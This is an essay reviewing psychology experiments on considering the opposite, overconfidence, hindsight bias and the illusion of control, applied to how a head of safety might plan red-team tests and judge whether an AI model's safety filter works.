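The researchers either told people directly to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A desire to please the experimenter does not easily explain this result, because the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the experimenter wanted.

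These experiments measured bias in how people sought and weighed evidence, not whether their confidence matched their accuracy. They may be more relevant to red-team framing than the quiz experiments, because planning a red-team exercise means deciding what evidence to seek. A planner who believes the safeguards are strong could design an exercise likely to confirm this, much as someone who thinks a stranger is outgoing might ask mainly about parties.

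Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning that an event happened, that one would have predicted it, has found a similar effect. Koriat and colleagues describe earlier work in which warning people about the bias or encouraging them to work harder didn't reduce it, but asking them to explain how the event that didn't happen could have happened reduced it greatly.

There is also some evidence from experts in a real-world setting. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The number affected experts less when they listed arguments against it. Red-team planners may face anchors too, such as the previous model's attack success rate, but the experiment did not test whether listing such arguments helps experts design better tests.

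### Which alternatives work?

The opposite of a judgement is not always obvious. If the head of safety expects a lone undergraduate to misuse the model, the opposite could be an expert, a criminal group or nobody at all. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people did not need to consider the exact opposite to reduce bias, as long as the alternative seemed plausible.

Their three studies started from the known bias that people think an event is more likely once they have explained how it could happen, even if they know it is hypothetical. A planner who has just written several pages on why an exercise will catch any dangerous behaviour may have convinced themselves in the same way.

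In Study 1, 307 students read files about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, then judged whether a willingness to take risks goes with success. The researchers had balanced the files so that they showed no relationship. Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2 on a scale from 1 (a strong negative relationship) to 13 (a strong positive one). The average was 10.1 among those who explained why risk-takers might do better and 5.9 among those who explained why they might do worse. Other students explained two different relationships in turn, with "no relationship" as one of the options. Their averages were between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever pair they explained.

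Hirt and Markman could rule out two simple accounts of this result. If people had split the difference between their two explanations, different pairs would have produced different averages. Nor had the second explanation merely confused them, since they didn't choose the midpoint of the scale or become less confident in their ratings. The researchers think a plausible second explanation makes the outcome seem less predictable, which leads people to imagine further possibilities on their own. When justifying their ratings, students who had explained two relationships were just as likely to mention the one they had not explained.

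However, the second explanation only brought the students' ratings back to those of students who had explained nothing. Those students also saw a positive relationship that was not in the files, with an estimated correlation of about 0.3. Considering an alternative might similarly undo the effect of writing a persuasive plan, but leave in place any mistaken beliefs the planner already had.

Study 2 fits less well with the idea that people need contrary evidence. The researchers told 548 students about two high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, before they were due to play each other. Students who explained a convincing Norwood win favoured Norwood in their predictions. Those who explained both a convincing and a narrow Norwood win did not, even though the facts they remembered still favoured Norwood. Explaining two ways the same team could win was apparently enough to remove the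 bias.

In the quiz experiments, by contrast, giving supporting reasons did not reduce overconfidence. One difference is that the quiz participants had chosen their own answers, while the football students had explained a result the researchers gave them. People may find it easier to abandon somebody else's conclusion than their own. If so, the quiz is probably the better comparison for a head of safety who wrote the plan and believes in it.

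Study 3 tested how plausible the alternative had to be. In 1993, 115 baseball enthusiasts estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first in their seven-team division.

| What they explained first | Average estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
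| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were a new team that hardly anyone expected to do well, and explaining how they could win made no significant difference. Hirt and Markman expected this, because a far-fetched explanation may only make the original prediction seem more sensible. Choosing an alternative because it is dramatic could therefore be counterproductive for the head of safety, who might dismiss a plot by a hostile government but take seriously one by a chemistry graduate with a year to spare.

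### Better judgement or just less confidence?

In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, overconfidence fell by 0.063, of which 0.023 came from lower stated confidence and 0.040 from a higher proportion of correct answers. The drop in confidence was statistically significant but the improvement in answers was not, so the experiment does not establish how far people's judgement improved.

*Categorical Confidence* raises the possibility that asking for contradicting reasons simply hints to people that they should lower their probabilities, without giving them a better sense of how much they know. The lack of any correlation between confidence and the strength of contrary reasons fits this interpretation. Such a hint would still help a head of safety who is too sure of everything, but it would not help them find the weak point in a plan.

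Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured accuracy directly. They had people consider the opposite to produce a second estimate, then averaged each person's two estimates. If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 110 and 120, the average is 115, which is no better than picking one at random. If they are 110 and 80, the errors partly cancel and the average is 95. The second estimate can therefore be less accurate than the first and still improve the average. With a first estimate of 110, any second estimate between 70 and 110 would do so.

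In one experiment, 101 students at the University of Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Fifty of them then had to assume that their first estimates were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether they had gone too high or too low, and estimate again. The other 51 made a second estimate without these instructions. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for students who considered the opposite and by 0.3% for those who only estimated again. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of another randomly chosen student reduced it by 7.1%.

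A person's own second estimate therefore improved accuracy a little over half as much as someone else's. Of the 50 students, 36 became more accurate, but 12 became less accurate. A head of safety who can ask a knowledgeable colleague for an independent estimate should probably do that first.

*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* disputes even this modest advantage. It argues that the advantage disappears under measures of accuracy that do not depend on how often people repeated their first answer. On that view, people who changed few answers may have sensed when they could not improve them, and forcing them to change more did not help.

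In a larger experiment in *Think Twice and Then*, Herzog and Hertwig asked 285 students to estimate percentages, such as the share of people over 15 who can read and write. One group had to think of reasons their estimate could be wrong before entering even their first answer. Those first answers were about 1.6 percentage points closer to the truth than other students' first answers, and the typical error was nearly 19 points. The gain is small, but this is some of the better evidence that the technique can improve a judgement as well as lower confidence in it.

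Averaging the two estimates helped less than in 2009. It reduced the error by about 1.9% among students who considered the opposite before their second estimate, and made practically no difference for those who just estimated again. The second estimates were slightly worse than the first, by about 0.9 points, so replacing the first estimate with the second would have reduced accuracy.

The head of safety could use this method to estimate how many serious routes to misuse remain. If they first say two and then, after considering the opposite, say eight, the experiments suggest that the average, five, is probably a better estimate than either number alone. But most choices in a red-team plan, such as which attacker to imitate, cannot be averaged. For those, the planner has to decide whether a contrary reason is good enough to change the plan, and none of these experiments tested how well people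 do this.

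## When does considering the opposite fail or backfire?

Considering the opposite is unlikely to help people who don't know enough to see what they have missed, or who consider the alternatives and find none plausible. It does little to widen estimate ranges that are too narrow, and it could worsen the calibration of people who weren't already overconfident. In some experiments, struggling to think of contrary reasons even made people surer of their original belief, but there are serious doubts about the data. The participants in these studies were mostly students and online volunteers, and none was judging an AI model.

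### Can a long list of reasons backfire?

Suppose a colleague asks the head of safety for ten reasons the safeguards might fail. The first two come easily, the next few take effort, and after seven the head of safety can't think of any more. They might conclude from this difficulty that there can't be many ways for the safeguards to fail. They would then become more confident in the safeguards, even though they had just listed seven reasons to doubt them.

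The possibility that considering the opposite could backfire comes from a 1991 study by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues. People who recalled 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. They apparently took the difficulty of finding 12 examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive. When they could blame the difficulty on distracting music, the pattern reversed. Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect.

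Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker applied the idea to hindsight bias in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had, and some were not told the outcome. Those told an outcome listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Students then estimated how likely each outcome had been. The table shows the average probability they gave to the outcome they were told or, if they were not told one, to a win by one side.

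| | No outcome given | Outcome, no list | Outcome, two thoughts | Outcome, ten thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (56 students) | 45% | not tested | 55% | 76% |
| Experiment 2 (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

In both experiments, students who tried to list ten thoughts showed the most hindsight bias. They managed only about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second. In the second experiment, students who found the task harder also gave the reported outcome a higher probability (a correlation of 0.78). The evidence that a long list does harm is much clearer than the evidence that a short list helps, because the difference between 54% and 58% could easily be chance.

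Predicting whether safeguards will hold is more like predicting an exam result than judging a past war. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) asked psychology students to rate their chance of success on an upcoming exam on an 11-point scale. Among students who listed nothing, those asked four weeks ahead averaged 8.2, and those asked a few minutes before the exam averaged 7.0. Listing three ways to fail lowered the early average to 6.9. But listing twelve ways to fail just before the exam raised the later average to 8.0, about as high as for students who listed nothing four weeks ahead.

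It is hard to know how much weight to give these results. Lawrence Sanna, the first author of both papers, resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher reported odd statistical patterns in Sanna's data. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* lists several retracted papers, including one on how subjective ease affects judgements of the past, but does not name the 2002 paper. In the Replication Index blog post *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Uli Schimmack argues that researchers should stop citing Sanna's remaining papers on this topic. A large meta-analysis included nine effects from those papers, and all nine were bigger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers typically found. Schwarz replied that the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and saw no reason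 to think the pattern wouldn't replicate. Schwarz also said that Sanna had run the experiments without Schwarz present.

Evidence from other laboratories is mixed. That meta-analysis, by Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), covered 263 studies of the ease-of-retrieval effect and found a medium-sized average effect, though publication bias may account for up to a third of it. Larger replications of the 1991 assertiveness study have failed. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021), one project repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample, and the assertiveness study was the only one that didn't replicate. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports three studies in which the effect did not change eyewitnesses' confidence, and a failed replication of the 1991 study with 661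 people. In most of those studies the task felt harder, as intended, but this didn't affect people's judgements.

A backfire from long lists is therefore plausible but not well established. It would not contradict Koriat and colleagues' earlier finding that writing down every available reason improved calibration, because their participants had no quota to meet and gave only about three reasons per question, counting both sides. If long lists do backfire, it is probably because people are asked for more reasons than they have.

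How people explain the difficulty of listing thoughts may also matter. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a 2003 paper by Sanna and Schwarz, listing 12 thoughts increased hindsight bias unless people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. This result needs the same caution as the others. But if a head of safety runs out of ideas about biological misuse, they should at least ask whether a biologist would have thought of more.

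### When people don't know what they are missing

People who consider the opposite can only draw contrary reasons from what they already know. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue that overconfidence comes partly from neglecting missing information, as well as from underweighting contrary evidence. Their example is the American belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Few people asked why Saddam Hussein was not cooperating with inspectors. Recognizing that they didn't know why would have been a reason for less confidence, even though it was not evidence that the weapons didn't exist.

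In their first study, 134 students gave reasons for how sure they were of their answers to three quiz questions, then rated how much each reason concerned something unknown. For each additional point on the seven-point scale, overconfidence was about four percentage points lower. The balance of reasons for and against the chosen answer did not predict overconfidence. The link between unknowns and lower overconfidence was only a correlation, and people who already felt unsure may have mentioned more unknowns.

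The next two studies were experiments. Some participants wrote two reasons in favour of options they had rejected, a version of considering the opposite adapted from Koriat and colleagues. Others listed two pieces of missing information that would have helped them answer. In Study 2, 254 people answered four-option questions, and each person received one prompt or none. In Study 3, 250 people answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten with one. The arrows in the table show the change between those two sets.

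| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Study 2: reasons for an alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Study 2: unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Study 3: reasons for an alternative | 68.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 62.6% | 4.5 → 3.4 points |
| Study 3: unknowns | 67.8% → 62.8% | 62.3% → 62.0% | 5.5 → 0.8 points |

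Listing unknowns significantly reduced overconfidence in both studies, while considering the alternative did not significantly reduce it in either. However, the direct comparison between the two was not significant for overconfidence in either study (p = 0.16 in Study 3), so these results don't establish that listing unknowns reduces overconfidence more. The evidence that listing unknowns works better was clearer for lowering confidence than for reducing overconfidence.

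The most encouraging result for considering the alternative came in Study 2, where correct answers rose from 38% to 44%. Walters and colleagues think some people noticed better evidence for another option and switched to it. A planner would want this kind of improvement, but it did not recur in Study 3.

These experiments used different questions and prompt wording from those of Koriat and colleagues, so they are not exact replications. Still, the Study 3 result is similar to the small, non-significant drop in overconfidence that Koriat and colleagues found when they asked for a single contradicting reason. Giving one or two contrary reasons may do little to reduce overconfidence.

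Listing unknowns doesn't help people find the ones they would first have to learn about. Walters and colleagues distinguish these from unknowns that people can recognise when prompted. An intelligence analyst who considers what is missing may realise that nobody knows whether Iraq has enriched uranium, but only if the analyst already knows that nuclear weapons need it. Similarly, a head of safety with no laboratory experience may not know which practical skills a would-be attacker lacks, and so may not notice that nobody tested whether the model can supply them. Neither listing unknowns nor considering the opposite would fix this, but asking someone with the right expertise might.

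### Ranges that stay too narrow

Overprecision in numerical estimates has been particularly hard to reduce. In *Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) tested three methods that professional decision analysts use to widen ranges. The participants, 110 students in Turin, estimated quantities such as the area of Italy and the expected rise in sea level.

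Each student first gave a lowest and a highest value and was supposed to be absolutely sure that the truth lay between them. The researchers then asked for the rest of the student's probability distribution. With the fixed-probability method, students named the values that matched given probabilities. With the fixed-value method, the researchers chose values within the range and students gave the probabilities.

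Students then tried to find fault with their own limits. Half considered counterfactuals by asking themselves whether they could explain how the truth might lie below their lowest value or above their highest. If they could, they had to widen the range. The other half imagined a bet in which they would pay €100 if the truth fell beyond a limit and receive €1 otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should reject this bet unless they think the chance of losing is below 1 in 101. Students who rejected it had to widen the range.

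Students changed at least one limit in only 262 of 824 cases, or about 32%. Counterfactuals prompted significantly more changes than bets, but this did not improve the ranges much. The truth fell outside students' 90% ranges about 50% of the time, compared with the 10% expected under good calibration, and the treatments made no overall difference. The fixed-value method led to slightly fewer misses than the fixed-probability method, but this could have been chance (p = 0.07).

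The true miss rate was probably even higher, because the researchers removed 107 misses before the analysis. They judged these responses too extreme to be credible because the student's whole range lay above three times the true value or below a third of it. Some may have been typing or unit errors.

Ferretti and colleagues think the fixed-value method did little because it only divided up a range that the students had already set too narrowly. They suggest having someone else set the limits, although this could create a new anchor. The counterfactual question has a similar weakness. A student who can't think of an explanation for a surprising value leaves the range alone, and failing to imagine such values may be why the range was too narrow.

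The researchers also asked students which side of their middle estimate they would rather bet on, and had them move the estimate if they preferred one side. Students preferred one side in about half the cases. With the fixed-probability method, 59% of the estimates in those cases moved closer to the truth, 32% moved further away, and the rest stayed the same. With the fixed-value method, estimates improved about as often as they got worse.

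### Considering every outcome can reinforce the first guess

Another way to make people consider alternatives is to show them every possible outcome and have them assign a probability to each. Earlier research found that people who built such a belief distribution ended up with wider ranges than people who stated a range directly. However, the format alone may have caused this, because people given a row of boxes might put a little probability in each one, even if they think some outcomes are impossible.

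Hu and Simmons avoided this problem in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence* (2023) by asking everyone the same question about their confidence. In ten preregistered studies, about 11,000 people predicted sports results or other people's preferences, then said how likely their best guess was to be right, which usually meant within a few points of the truth. They were overconfident in every condition of every study. In one study of American football scores, they gave their predictions an average 60% chance of being right, but only 38% were.

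Hu and Simmons expected belief distributions to help. They also tried three simpler tasks meant to make people think about other outcomes. The table compares each task with only making a prediction.

| Task | Studies | Change in stated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a probability to every outcome | 9 | From about −1 to +5 points; a significant rise in five studies |
| Give a second and third best guess | 2 | About 0 and +4 points; a significant rise in one study |
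| Rate how surprising each outcome would be | 1 | +3 points; not significant |
| Select every outcome that is possible | 3 | −2, +3 and +2 points; none significant |

None of the tasks reliably reduced overconfidence, and belief distributions usually increased it. The effect of belief distributions did not depend on whether people made their prediction before or after building the distribution. Selecting the possible outcomes lowered confidence slightly on a separate rating scale in one study, but not in the next two.

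Belief distributions seem to backfire because most people gave more than half of the total probability to the three intervals closest to their own guess, which may have convinced them that they had been right all along. The format also seems to have led people to give probability to outcomes they had not considered possible, as Hu and Simmons suspected. In two studies, participants selected the outcomes they considered possible before building a distribution, and more than 60% then gave some probability to an outcome they had not selected.

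These findings fit those of Hirt and Markman, who found that explaining how an unlikely team could win did not sway baseball fans. In follow-up surveys by Hu and Simmons, people who became more confident after building a distribution often said the other outcomes had turned out to look unlikely. Many of those who became less confident said they had noticed possibilities they hadn't thought of. Hu and Simmons conclude that an exercise may have to convince people that the alternatives are more likely than they had believed, because considering them is not enough.

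Hu and Simmons did not study experts, and they do not claim that experts would react the same way. Still, a head of safety could easily make the same mistake by assigning probabilities to the number of serious routes to misuse that remain, putting nearly all of the probability on zero and one, and taking the resulting chart as confirmation.

### Making well-calibrated people too cautious

Considering the opposite could also do harm when people's confidence is already about right or too low. This is most likely with easy judgements, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). One explanation is that prior expectations keep their confidence from changing as much as the difficulty does, as in Moore and Healy's model described earlier.

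As an example with invented figures, suppose someone expects to get 70% of their answers right, and their confidence ends up halfway between 70% and their real score. Suppose also that considering the opposite lowers their confidence by five percentage points, whatever the question.

| | Correct | Confidence | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 50% | 60% | 10 points too high | 5 points too high |
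| Easy questions | 90% | 80% | 10 points too low | 15 points too low |

The same change cuts the error on hard questions by 50% but raises it by 50% on easy ones. An experiment with only hard questions would make the technique look better than it is.

In Study 3, Walters and colleagues tested whether listing unknowns also lowers confidence on topics where people are not overconfident. On topics where people were overconfident, such as calories and atomic weights, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On topics where they were well calibrated or underconfident, such as state populations, underconfidence rose from 2.6 to 3.9 points, a change that could be due to chance. Planners would want this pattern, and it makes sense because people should find more unknowns where they know less. But the difference in effect between the two kinds of topic was only marginally significant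 (p = 0.063), so it needs confirmation.

Considering the alternative had no significant effect on either kind of topic. The study therefore provides no evidence that the method corrects selectively or that it overcorrects. Overcorrection remains a prediction based on the hard-easy effect and evidence that contrary reasons sometimes lower confidence indiscriminately.

For the head of safety, the risk depends on how hard the claim is to judge. "We have found every serious route to misuse" is hard to judge, so there is probably plenty of overconfidence to remove. Doubting a much easier claim, such as "The filter will block the exact prompt it blocked yesterday", could waste time that would be better used testing something else.

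### How large is the average benefit, and does it last?

Even where debiasing works, the average improvement seems to be small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that compared how often students in training and control groups committed biases, the average effect was *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

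Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much individuals vary:

*g* = (difference between the group averages / pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3/(4*N* − 9)),

where *N* is the total number of people and the last term is a small correction that matters mainly in small studies. If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students. With no effect the figure would be 50%, and the confidence interval corresponds to a range from about 56% to 65%.

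This average may be too high. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how researchers ran or reported it could have distorted the result, and there was some risk of publication bias. The review also covered many biases and teaching methods, so 0.26 does not measure the effect of considering the opposite alone. Swaryandini and colleagues say it is still unclear whether improvements on targeted tasks lead to better real-world decisions.

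*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) provides the best reason for optimism about this. Graduate business students in Paris played a detective video game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game put them in situations that bring out confirmation bias, gave them feedback on their mistakes, and taught them to look for evidence against a hypothesis. In a separate course, the students worked on a business case about whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and its data showed that engine failure was nearly certain in the cold. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected.

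Of the 182 students who had already trained by playing the game, 58.8% wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. The paper describes trained students as 29% less likely to race, but these percentages imply a relative reduction of about 19%. There was no clear sign that the effect faded. Among students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained 11 days earlier, but the difference was not significant.

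This is stronger evidence of transfer than a quiz that resembles the training, but it has weaknesses. Students chose their own training sessions, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the trained students scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. The result held up when the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades, and when they looked only at students who trained within a few days of the case, who should have been more alike. But the decision was a classroom exercise, and well over half of the trained students got it wrong.

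In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). The training may therefore have made them less inclined to build a case for their first impression, rather than better at finding contrary evidence. It is also possible that they chose first and then wrote arguments to match their choice.

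The study is only indirect evidence about considering the opposite. The students had extensive practice and personal feedback, which a single written prompt doesn't provide. The study also didn't replicate the 1984 experiments by Lord and colleagues, although the game included a similar exercise about testing whether a stranger is an extravert.

### The limits as predictions

These experiments suggest six general predictions, some with much better support than others.

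1. **Too many reasons.** Demanding more contrary reasons than people can easily find will help less than asking for a few, and may strengthen the original belief. This is the least secure prediction, because the direct evidence comes from Sanna's experiments.
2. **Missing knowledge.** People will not discover problems that they lack the expertise to recognise. Asking what information is missing will lower their confidence more than asking for contrary reasons, but will not supply the expertise.
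3. **Narrow ranges.** People who imagine how the truth could fall outside their range will usually leave the range alone, and it will still be too narrow.
4. **Implausible alternatives.** Reviewing outcomes that people consider unlikely will not make them less confident. Assigning a probability to each outcome will often make them more confident.
5. **Overcorrection.** Where people are already well calibrated or underconfident, as they often are on easy questions, anything that lowers their confidence across the board will make their calibration worse.
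6. **Small gains.** The average improvement will be small, and many people will still make the original mistake. Training with practice and feedback can carry over to a new kind of problem, but a single prompt may not.

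## Does it reduce the illusion of control?

Getting people to look at what happens when they don't act can reduce the illusion of control, in one experiment by half. This technique is related to considering the opposite but differs from it, and experiments that came closer to considering the opposite had mixed results. The participants were mostly schoolchildren, students and online volunteers who judged imaginary medicines or flashing screens, so applying the findings to a safeguard on an AI model takes some extrapolation.

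The head of safety might experience the illusion of control after tightening a filter. If the model then gives very few harmful answers, the filter may seem to be the reason, even though the model might have given very few without the change.

### What Langer's lotteries measured

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the illusion of control in 1975 with six studies of games of chance. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best known. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them; 27 chose their own ticket and 26 were given one. Shortly before the draw, Langer's team offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

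In another study, people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket either over several days or all at once. They could then swap it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of those who learned them all at once.

Langer defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. A resale price measures that only indirectly. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* that people who chose a ticket may simply have liked the player on it, or feared they would regret selling a winner.

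Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, participants either chose or were given numbers or colours in simple lotteries. Those who chose did not feel more likely to win than those who were given theirs, and they did not bet more money. In some later experiments, a minority thought the box they had chosen was more likely to contain a prize. But they had favoured that box before choosing it, so the choice reflected their belief rather than causing it.

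Clark and Wohl accept that choosing has very little effect by itself, but they still think it is one of several things that can strengthen a belief that a game involves more than chance. Early success may be another. In a companion study, Langer and Roth found that people who won early in a game of pure chance credited themselves with more skill. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, which records attempts to repeat that study, lists a successful online replication from 2022 with a smaller effect than expected. Early success seems more relevant to a red-team exercise than the choice of a lottery ticket, because the head of safety might read too much into a first week without a harmful answer.

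### Comparing outcomes with and without the action

In later experiments, researchers used tasks in which they could calculate how much control people really had. The usual measure, which Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, explain, is called contingency:

Δp = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

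The first term is how often the outcome occurs when somebody acts, and the second is how often it occurs when nobody does. A Δp of 0 means that the action makes no difference, and a Δp of 1 means that the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it. The comparison only works if the two sets of cases are otherwise alike. A fertiliser will look effective if the farm using it is in a rainy region and the comparison farm is in a desert.

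Suppose someone tests a useless headache remedy on 40 people, 75% of whom would recover quickly with or without it. They give it to 32 people, 24 of whom recover, and withhold it from eight, six of whom recover. The contingency, or difference in recovery rates, is 24/32 − 6/8 = 0. But the tester has seen 24 recoveries after a dose and only six without one, and could easily conclude that the remedy works.

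People are prone to this mistake because they give most weight to cases in which the action and the outcome occurred together. Acting more often produces more of these coincidences. *Illusions of causality*, a research review, reports that the illusion is significantly stronger when the supposed cause is present 75% of the time than when it is present 25% of the time. The illusion is also stronger when the outcome is common. In a classic experiment described in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, people who pressed a button that had no effect on a green light thought they had more control when the light came on often.

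People also tend to choose uninformative cases. Barberia and colleagues connect this to a general habit of testing a hypothesis by checking cases where it predicts that the outcome will occur. A person who takes a remedy for every headache never learns how quickly the headaches would have gone away without it.

People can have an illusion of control without an inflated view of themselves. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often reported controlling events they had not influenced, mainly when their actions happened to correlate with the events. Simulations showed that sensitivity to these chance correlations was enough to produce the illusion.

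### A safeguard with a 99.5% clean record

A red team faces the same problem in an extreme form, because the harmless answers a developer wants are usually very common. Suppose the head of safety's team makes 400 attempts with a new filter on and gets two harmful answers, so 99.5% of the answers are harmless. The team then repeats the same 400 attempts with the filter off and gets three harmful answers.

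| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Share harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 2 | 398 | 99.5% |
| Filter off | 3 | 397 | 99.25% |

The contingency between the filter and a harmless answer is 0.995 − 0.9925 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. Even this difference could easily be luck. If the filter did nothing, each of the five harmful answers would be equally likely to turn up with it on or off, so there would be a 50% chance of three or more turning up with it off.

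Concluding that the filter is useless would be just as wrong. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 94% reduction in harmful answers to nearly a sixfold increase. The team would need roughly 15,600 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0.5% and 0.75% at the usual 5% threshold.

If the team had instead got 120 harmful answers with the filter off, the record with the filter on would still be 99.5%, but the contingency would be 0.295 and the filter would clearly be preventing many harmful answers. The 99.5% alone is therefore of almost no use for measuring the filter's effect. It is some evidence of how the model responds to attempts of this kind, which may be what the company most wants to know.

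A developer that removes the safeguards to test what a model can do already has some of the missing information. But the comparison is fair only if the testers make the same attempts and put in the same effort with and without the safeguards.

### Training people to look at what happens without the action

Barberia and colleagues tested an 80-minute workshop on 62 secondary school students, 60 of whom provided usable data. The instructors gave the students a piece of ordinary ferrite and told them it improved physical and mental ability. The students tried it while doing puzzles and exercises, with either no comparison or a poor one. The instructors then taught them to compare how often an outcome occurs with and without its supposed cause, and revealed that the ferrite did nothing.

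The researchers measured the illusion by having each student play a doctor who decides whether to give a new drug to each of 40 imaginary patients. With one drug, 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. With another, 75% recovered if they took it and 12.5% if they did not. Half of the students did this before the workshop and half after.

| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
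|---|---|---|
| Rating of the useless drug (0 to 100) | 62 | 31 |
| Rating of the effective drug (0 to 100) | 70 | 72 |
| Share of patients given the useless drug | 75% | 56% |

The workshop halved the rating of the useless drug and barely changed the rating of the effective one. A planner would want this selective doubt, but there was little sign of it in the experiments on considering the opposite.

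A later study with undergraduates, *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, raises the concern that the test was too similar to the lesson to show that students could apply what they learned elsewhere. The untrained students also hadn't attended a different workshop for comparison.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*. They used a version of the training with 1,668 students in 40 Spanish schools, and the comparison classes had a workshop on astronomy and space travel first. The paper's statistics imply that a randomly chosen trained student would rate the useless drug lower than a randomly chosen untrained student about 74% of the time (counting ties as half), where 50% would mean no effect.

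Six months later, 348 students judged injections that were supposed to make evil aliens harmless, a story unlike anything in the lesson. The equivalent figure was about 63%, and the researchers calculated that about half of the original effect remained. This is more encouraging than most of the evidence on whether debiasing lasts, although a classroom exercise about aliens is very different from a decision about releasing a product.

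Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tested whether such training works by motivating people or by informing them. Offering online participants up to £2 for an accurate judgement did not reduce the illusion, whether they learned of the bonus before or after seeing the patients. Short instructions on how to judge cause and effect did reduce it in conditions that tend to produce a strong illusion. Lord and colleagues similarly found that asking people to be fair did little to reduce their bias. These findings suggest that people need a better procedure more than they need extra motivation.

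In the first of these experiments, participants with a generous imaginary budget also treated more patients and had a stronger illusion of control than those with a tight one. A company that can afford to run every safeguard all the time may have a similar problem, since it rarely sees what its model would do without them.

### How close is this to considering the opposite?

Both methods direct attention to something people tend to neglect. If the head of safety considers the opposite, they might write, "The model may have refused these requests even without the filter." They would be right to raise this doubt, but only a test with the filter off can show how far it is justified. The training teaches people to collect evidence they don't yet have, such as the result of this test, whereas considering the opposite draws on what they already know.

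However, new evidence explained only part of the benefit. In the Spanish schools, a statistical analysis attributed about a third of the effect to trained students withholding the drug more often, which let them see more untreated patients. The rest may have come from giving those patients more weight. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* notes that a version for undergraduates also worked when students observed cases without deciding who received the treatment. Making people think about neglected evidence therefore seems to help even when they can't gather more of it, and this is closer to what considering the opposite is meant to do.

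A warning alone may be too weak to reduce the illusion of control. *Fighting the Illusion of Control* (Vadillo, Matute and Blanco, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people tried to control flashes on a screen by pressing the space bar. Telling half of them that they might have no control made no difference to how much control they thought they had.

Vadillo and colleagues then tried showing people another cause. Twenty students used a joystick to try to stop unpleasant flashes, which lasted either one or five seconds whatever the students did. For half of the students, a pattern of asterisks appeared just before each flash stopped. These students rated their own influence at 34.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no asterisks.

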